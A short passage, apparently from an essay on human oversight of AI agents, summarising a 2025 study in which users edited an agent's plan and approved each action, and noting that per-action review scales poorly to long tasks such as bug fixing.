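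*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) had users edit an agent's written plan for everyday jobs such as planning a trip or exchanging currency, then approve or change each action as the agent carried it out. Someone who has read the plan knows what each action is supposed to achieve, so they are less likely to mistake a step towards the key for wandering. Reviewing every action is manageable for a currency exchange, but much less so when an agent takes a hundred steps to fix a bug.
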